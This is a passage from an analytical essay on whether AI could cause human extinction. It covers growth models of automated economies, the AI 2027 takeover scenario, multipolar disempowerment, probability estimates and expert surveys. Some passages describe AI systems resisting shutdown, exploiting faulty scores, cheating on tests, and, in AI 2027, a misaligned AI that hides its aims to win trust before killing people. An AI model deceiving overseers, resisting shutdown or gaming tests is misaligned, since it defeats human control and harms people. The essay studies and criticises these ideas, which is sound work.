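A version with only one product shows the idea. Suppose a share $a$ of each year's output gets used up as materials, a share $d$ replaces worn-out equipment, and it takes $k$ units of equipment to produce one unit of output a year. If everything left over becomes new equipment, output grows at the rate

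$$g=\frac{1-a-d}{k}$$

With the illustrative values $a=0.5$, $d=0.1$ and $k=0.6$, the growth rate is 0.67 a year, and output doubles in about a year. If people consume half of what is left over, the growth rate halves and output takes about two years to double.

Binder does this for roughly 400 American industries, using 2017 government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. The calculation has to handle them together because steelworks need electricity and power stations need steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such a system. Binder argues that today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers to staff it. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out.

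*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* sets out Binder's method in full and accounts for construction time and for ore becoming harder to mine. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* then allows for a switch to production methods that better suit a machine economy.

| Source | Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 2017 methods, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Part 1 | the same, but people consume some of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
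| Part 3 | methods better suited to rapid growth | 4 to 8 months |

These are rates for an economy that already consists mostly of automated heavy industry. Getting there takes longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* describes an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share $s$ of the present economy's output every year. If it needs $\kappa$ units of capital for each unit of annual output, it catches up with the present economy after

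$$t=\frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g\kappa}{s}\right)$$

years. For example, with $g=0.6$, $\kappa=2$ and $s=0.1$, it takes a little over four years. If investors doubled their contribution to a fifth of the economy's output, it would still take more than three, because the sector has to do most of its own growing. Binder's fuller model has electricity generation doubling in about four years, and robot production rising from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

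He expects funding to be available. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour saves $720 a day, so it pays for itself in six weeks if it lasts that long without expensive repairs.

The calculation assumes that labour has already been automated, which Lee disputes. Binder acknowledges this assumption. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right, but that this is "a claim about technology rather than economics". Someone who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar criticism. They wrote that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

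### Ore, power, chips and permits

Critics have named several things that might run short. There is probably enough metal for a billion robots. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 60 million tonnes in total, whereas mines produce about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore every year. Copper matters more if the whole economy grows too. Miners now dig rock containing about 0.5 per cent copper, compared with about 2 per cent in 1900, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper sits inside other minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so Binder finds that declining ore grades slow growth only slightly.

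Energy is a more serious limit. Binder assumes that a working robot draws about a kilowatt, so a billion robots would need a million megawatts. That is more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, and it excludes the computers that control the robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would wreck the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. One commenter on Part 1 pointed out that four hours of battery storage is far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

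One commenter thought chip production could plausibly become the bottleneck, perhaps after a few doublings, because the industry is extremely complicated and has long lead times, which extra spending may not overcome. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that one of his larger sectors might hide a shortage. This is a weakness of the method, because a table of what industries buy, measured in dollars, shows that a chip plant needs lithography machines but not how few people know how to make them.

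Factories also take time to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most take one to two years. In an economy that doubles every ten months, tying up materials in an unfinished factory for two years means forgoing more than two doublings. Binder includes these delays and still estimates a doubling time well under two years, partly because he expects robots to build around the clock.

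Some of the work may also resist automation for a long time. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining task by then. This is quite a good argument about growth, but it doesn't support premise 4. An economy twenty times larger than today's would still stop if the people doing that one task stopped. It might be easier to stop than today's, because each of them would be keeping many more machines running.

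Binder accepts that regulation will slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. He expects that someone would allow the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to a neighbouring one, and if a country banned them, its rivals would become vastly richer and better armed. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics who expect the change to take decades, because slow factory building and regulation delay automation, limited computing power delays AI, and each delay prolongs the other.

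### A government that builds the robots

AI 2027, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, gives much less weight to the sceptics' obstacles. In the scenario, AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent around the end of that year, and machines run most of the economy by about 2029. Binder, who assumes no superintelligence, finds that the first doubling of output would take several years. The faster schedule in AI 2027 therefore depends on an AI that is far better than people at planning factories and persuading officials to allow them.

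In the version of the story that ends badly, the misaligned AI makes no attempt to escape from its data centre, because the company gives it more responsibility as long as it appears trustworthy. The United States, in a race with China, then uses it to industrialise quickly and build large numbers of robots. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues industrialising without people.

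This order of events addresses RAND's fourth requirement, because the AI waits until people have supplied the machines that replace its technicians. The order also explains how the AI gets past regulators and protesters. The government wants the robots for its own reasons, so the AI has to arrange a smooth rollout rather than overcome united opposition.

But the scenario requires the AI to hide its real aims from everyone during several years of contact with engineers, soldiers and rival systems, and to judge correctly that the robots can manage without people. A mistake about the suppliers of a single kind of bearing would ruin the whole plan. An unsure AI might do better to wait, but each year of waiting would give people another chance to discover what it intends. A scenario can show that a sequence of events is conceivable and coherent, but every extra step makes the sequence less probable.

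### Losing control without a takeover

Other theorists think people could lose control even if no AI plots to take it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how this could happen in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. His story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that use it fully make deals faster and more cheaply than companies that don't. The software soon replaces staff at every level, including chief executives.

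The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, some put up buildings or generate power, and others use robots to make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without buying anything from outside. Each company pursues a vague mixture of profit, size and market share, learned by imitating human business leaders. Governments worry, but they have come to rely on the web, and countries that join it do better than those that hold back. By the time people are sure that the companies are not acting in humanity's interest, the factories are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The web keeps using up farmland, fresh water and finally oxygen, none of which it needs to preserve.

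The production web scenario ends much as the paperclip story does, but no single AI has to hide its aims or win a war, and each company may do roughly what its owners asked for. Grey and Segerie include the production web in their survey and treat such dangers as "systemic" because they can arise even if no individual AI system behaves badly. An inspector who tested each company's software separately might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

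A common objection is that factories exist to serve customers. A commenter on Binder's work asked who would buy all the cars if the economy doubled so fast but people's appetites didn't. Another replied that if somebody built automated factories on an alien planet with unimportant native animals, the factories could go on doubling whether or not the animals wanted the products. The first commenter reasonably answered that this abandons the assumption that people are in control. As long as people own the factories and can direct them, production with no human purpose needs an explanation. An arms race may be part of it, since rival states can always want more weapons than the other side has.

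In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. They hold that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need listeners to pass them on. Voting and consumer choice give people direct influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think this influence depends on society's more basic need for human participation. If AI can do the work more cheaply, the pressure to treat people well weakens in all these areas at once. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to regain in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, for example, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

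Binder similarly compares fully automated states to states that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who get their money from oil rather than taxes can ignore their people, and often do. He fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Norway is a counterexample, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards. This suggests that countries with sound institutions when automation arrives may keep them.

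Walsh objected that planners, courts and protesters would block an AI's paperclip factories. Institutions do resist intruders, but theorists of gradual disempowerment worry about what the institutions themselves would choose under competition. People would have little reason to protest against factories that at first brought jobs or cheap goods, and a court that upholds property rights would protect an automated company that built them as it would any other company.

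The strength of the competition depends on how fast economies grow. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One automates everything and doubles its output every year, while the other keeps people in charge of important decisions and doubles its output every two years. After ten years the cautious country has 3 per cent of their combined output. If the two instead grow at 3 per cent and 2 per cent a year, the cautious country still has about 48 per cent after ten years, so it can take its time. The production web would therefore be as hard to resist as Critch suggests only if growth rates were something like Binder's. With slower growth, people would have decades to see what was happening.

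Seeing it might not be enough, though losing influence is not yet an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to machines does not permanently disempower people if they keep real decision rights, can replace the machines and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that catastrophe would follow has to explain how people would permanently lose all three. Critch's answer is that people would come to depend on the machines, as with the city that could halt its food lorries but not for long. If the web grows the food, shutting it down could kill as many people as leaving it running.

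### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that most of these arguments share. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but left people in charge. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and getting those products into widespread use. Inventions can come quickly, but organisations change slowly, especially where a mistake can kill someone. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign the building, reorganise the work and retrain staff as well as replace the steam engine with a motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

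Binder thinks delays in adoption matter little. He notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer did, and he calls a delay of a few years a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He compares AI workers to skilled immigrants who fit into existing jobs, whereas electric motors required a new kind of factory. His comparison works better for software, where an AI can use the tools a programmer already has, than for a cement works, which would have to buy and maintain the machines that replace its workers. Driverless taxis seem closer to the second case, since they took more than a decade to get from working prototypes to ordinary service.

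Narayanan and Kapoor also address the paperclip maximiser. They argue that companies don't hand over important decisions to a system that hasn't proved itself on lesser ones, and that an AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to the version of the story in which a foolish instruction leads directly to disaster, but a weaker one to AI 2027, where the AI passes every early test in order to be put in charge of a factory.

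Narayanan and Kapoor don't want safety to depend on the AI's goals. They argue that operators can instead limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it, audit its decisions and install devices that cut it off when something looks wrong. They expect more and more human work to consist of such supervision. Companies that neglect it tend to suffer, as Cruise did when a single crash led to a recall of its whole fleet. Chinese regulators acted much as this view predicts when they stopped issuing new robotaxi permits within weeks of the stoppage in Wuhan.

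Slow adoption helps less against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't have to happen quickly. Supervision costs money, so companies have an obvious reason to cut supervisors who almost never find a fault. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo changed its software so that its cars would ask people for help less often. The change was sensible and probably made the streets safer, but a company that makes many such changes over twenty years may end up with machines that nobody on its staff can run by hand. Regulators can require companies to keep staff who have those skills, as they do at nuclear power stations, but they would have to act while the skills still exist and before an accident has shown the need for them.

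## How likely it must be to deserve attention, and the charge that it is science fiction

Premise 5 is that the chance of a paperclip-style catastrophe is high enough to matter now. It concerns when to pay for precautions against an emergency that may never happen. For example, a regulator might make a company keep staff who can run its machines by hand. Someone can accept the premise and still expect things to turn out well, just as most people who insure a house don't expect it to burn down.

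### A loss with no second attempt

The usual case for premise 5 compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it might prevent. Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$ if nobody does anything and would cause a loss $L$. A precaution that costs $c$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the probability is worthwhile on average when

$$p\,r\,L>c$$

If there is a 1 per cent chance that all eight billion people alive will die, a precaution that removes a tenth of that chance saves eight million lives on average. The precaution could be very expensive and still be worthwhile.

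Extinction also rules out the usual way of making machines safe, which is to fix them after they fail, as Cruise did. Nobody would be left to correct the mistake, so people would have to act before the evidence was complete. Delaying a harmless AI system is also a less serious mistake than building a lethal one, because a country can reverse a delay but not an extinction.

Delay can also do permanent harm. If superintelligence could help with other dangers, as Bostrom hoped, a pause might leave people defenceless against one of them. The expected-loss argument therefore works best for precautions that have few drawbacks or help people learn more about the danger, such as outside evaluations of new models. It supports a long halt much less strongly.

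### Where Pascal's mugging begins

With a large enough $L$, the same reasoning seems to justify almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with twice the money. Pascal refuses because the mugger probably won't come back. The mugger then raises his offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal can't say that the chance is exactly zero, so he hands over the wallet. Anyone who decides by simply multiplying the probability by the payoff can be exploited in this way, because the promised payoff can always grow faster than the probability shrinks.

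Whether the AI argument has this fault depends on the probability and on whose lives count. The table counts only people alive today.

| Chance that everyone dies | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

Because $L$ is capped here, the expected loss falls in proportion to the probability. At one in a billion, the argument would justify only a modest effort. The mugging problem returns if $L$ also counts the trillions of people who might live in the future, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them could outweigh every present concern.

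At 1 per cent or more, the argument is ordinary risk management. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. Between about one in a thousand and one in a million, the lives of people now alive still justify some precautions, but only if evidence supports the estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell such small chances apart for an event with no precedent. Below one in a million, the case depends mostly on the size of the future, and the comparison with Pascal's mugger is fair. These boundaries are rough, and a very small $r$ can cause the same trouble as a very small $p$. A donor who hears that five dollars will cut the risk by one part in a trillion has good reason to compare the appeal to the mugger's.

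Most theorists who defend the argument put the probability of catastrophe at several per cent or more. They may be wrong, but critics have to show that this figure is too high, and calling the argument Pascal's mugging doesn't show that.

### Six premises, multiplied

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to build such a figure step by step. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

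| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
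| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The result is

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05$$

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Readers can substitute their own probabilities. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and write code, gets a total of about 10 per cent without changing the other four. Robots and automated factories matter mainly for the fifth premise. If they raised its probability from 40 to 60 per cent, the original total would rise from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. A reader who thinks machines will need human mechanics for many decades might lower that probability to 10 per cent, which gives a total of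 1.3 per cent. Physical reach therefore changes the total substantially, but the third premise could change it more, because the total would fall to zero if building safe systems turned out to be easy.

#### Too many steps

One complaint is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can bias the result downwards. People rarely feel sure enough to put anything at 99 per cent. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent will give a ten-step argument at most a 35 per cent chance, even if every step is nearly certain. It is also hard to estimate a later premise as if the earlier ones had come true. In a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have failed to control it, and an estimate for the fifth premise should take that into account.

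Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds that the conclusion could be true even if some of his premises were false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to the first set of numbers. But someone who estimates the probability of the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many things have to go wrong.

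#### Too much precision

The other complaint is that each number is a guess, so the product looks more exact than it is. Lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points reduces the product from 5 to 1.6 per cent, and raising them all by ten points, with the last capped at 100 per cent, increases it to 13 per cent. Few people could be confident that any one of the guesses was accurate to within ten points.

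Carlsmith reports that the overall risk varied from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he put in low and high values, and that his main estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He gives numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" would make disagreements harder to find. That is a good reason to publish the six probabilities, but not to treat 5 per cent as a measurement. The calculation shows that a person with moderate opinions about each step ends up with a risk of a few per cent, well above the level at which Pascal's mugging becomes a problem.

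### What people say when asked

Carlsmith warns that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for being worried about it. Surveys can reach people outside that group. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes surveys that asked AI researchers for forecasts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it in 2023, and that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent.

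The latest round dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the same general question. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

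Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. For the 2023 round, Katja Grace, Korzekwa and others checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Even if everyone who didn't answer in 2024 would have said zero, the mean would still be about 1.4 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two events are nearly the same, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view of the future on which to base a probability.

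The Forecasting Research Institute also asks superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave about 0.4 per cent. For a later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about an event that killed more than 10 per cent of people within five years. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such an event by 2100 at 10 per cent from AI and 15 per cent from any cause.

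The most widely reported estimates came from inside an AI company. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* adds that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, which many reports left out. His estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

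These figures are often quoted together, although they answer different questions.

| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | about 0.4% (median) |
| Expert panel, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% (median) |
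| Hubinger, 2026 | extinction from AI | about 2036 | over 10% |

Other studies use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM adds that such odds over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe in that study, and Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion.

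#### What the numbers can support

The surveys show that worry about extinction isn't confined to a fringe or to employees of AI companies, but they also show little agreement about how likely it is. Grey and Segerie list personal estimates ranging from under 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent.

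No survey can show that the true figure is 10 per cent. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but nobody has had any practice at predicting extinction. AI researchers know how the systems work but have no special record as forecasters, while superforecasters have such a record mostly for events a few months or years ahead. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. These remarks are compatible, because 10 per cent can be a sensible guess even if nobody knows whether it is right.

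A probability also doesn't settle what to do. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent of researchers wanted more work on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower pace and 29 per cent the current pace.

### Science fiction

Some critics think the subject is too far-fetched to assign it a probability. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, said in an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times that the arguments are unsound. He called them "sci-fi" and said they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking".

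Pointing out that the argument resembles science fiction doesn't identify a false premise. Writers imagined submarines and trips to the Moon before engineers achieved either, but they also imagined time machines. The reasonable worry behind the label is that a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Carlsmith partly shares this worry. He has a sense that visions of the future of this kind usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered, and he tried to allow for this in his numbers. The objection is a good reason to lower an estimate, especially one that rests on a detailed scenario such as AI 2027, but not to lower it to zero.

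Coxon has also admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. A critic may ask why anyone should fear an outcome that the people warning of it can't describe. Defenders often answer that a beginner who plays a chess champion can predict the result without predicting the moves. That works in chess because we already know that the champion is better and that nothing outside the board matters. The analogy assumes that an AI could have a comparable advantage over people who control the power supply, which is the point in question in premises 3 and 4.

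### Recruitment and marketing

Guerrero-Saade also suspects that the leading laboratories like these arguments because they help with recruitment. Mark O'Connell, who met Bostrom's circle while researching his 2017 book *To Be a Machine*, writes in The Irish Times that they may attract investors too, who may conclude that a product powerful enough to wipe out humanity in the wrong hands could make them extremely rich. He adds that the technology industry has lobbied relentlessly against regulation, and that by guardrails its leaders mean self-regulation.

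Coxon anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in the post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He added that many executives tone down their fears in public. A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a press release, though sincere people can still be wrong. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of interviews that Palisade Research published to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

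Her advice is sensible, and it applies most to what companies claim about the power of their own products. But commercial motives can't explain the argument's origin, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about paperclips in 2003, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. They don't explain the survey results either. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find names. O'Connell's point about lobbying gives more reason to distrust the remedies companies propose than to think there is no danger.

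O'Connell doesn't believe the extinction scenario, but he finds a "poetic truth" in it. He reads the paperclip maximiser as a metaphor for companies that treat human lives as raw material for profit. This reading is close to Critch's production web, except that Critch thinks such companies could literally use up what people need to live.

### Attention for present harms

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms that AI already causes, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights. If they are right, even true warnings about extinction draw attention away from these harms.

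The claim is partly testable. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

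AI researchers seem to have similar priorities. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, warranted substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. These results suggest that people can worry about both dangers but usually put the nearer one first.

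However, people reading headlines don't have to divide a budget, and none of these studies measures competition for time or money. A legislature has limited days for debate, and a foundation that pays for research into superintelligence can't spend the same money on studying bias in hiring software. This competition matters less for policies that address both kinds of risk, such as independent audits or a duty to report incidents, and more for research that would be useful only if a superintelligence appeared.

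### Can anything count against it?

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski compared AI risk to string theory, as something fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. Critics also complain that defenders can answer every practical objection by imagining a cleverer machine. If a critic points out that the AI would need a laboratory, defenders can reply that it would persuade a technician to help. If the critic says the technician might report it, they can reply that the AI would foresee that too.

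The charge of science fiction is fair when defenders explain how an AI would overcome obstacles only by saying that it is clever. If the AI overcomes every obstacle by definition, a story about it provides no evidence of how hard the obstacles are. Defenders make a stronger case when they give a mechanism that others can check, as MIRI does when it says that simulation can replace physical tests.

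But Cegłowski's comparison now fits the early premises poorly. Researchers can give a model a faulty score and see whether the model exploits it, or tell a model that it is about to be shut down and see what it does. Some results have gone against the theorists, such as the finding that clearer instructions removed the resistance to shutdown. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto separate claims, such as the claim that capable misaligned systems will seek power, so readers can weigh the evidence for each. Carlsmith chose the date 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should live to see his claims "falsified or confirmed". Researchers cannot test the final step, human extinction, by experiment, but the same is true of an all-out nuclear war.

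Probability theory offers a check on whether someone is treating evidence fairly. Let $H$ be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and $E$ the event that the next model misbehaves in tests. Then

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

Today's estimate must be an average of the estimates one would hold after each result. Suppose a theorist puts $H$ at 10 per cent and thinks misbehaviour is as likely as not. If misbehaviour would raise the estimate to 15 per cent, good behaviour must lower it to 5 per cent. A theorist who would raise the estimate in both cases has miscalculated.

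METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating passes this check only if good behaviour can sometimes lower the estimate of risk. The estimate should fall if deep access to a developer's systems showed that a model had really improved, and rise if it showed that the model was hiding its misbehaviour. Without that access, a clean test result would be compatible with both explanations, and neither side could learn much from it.
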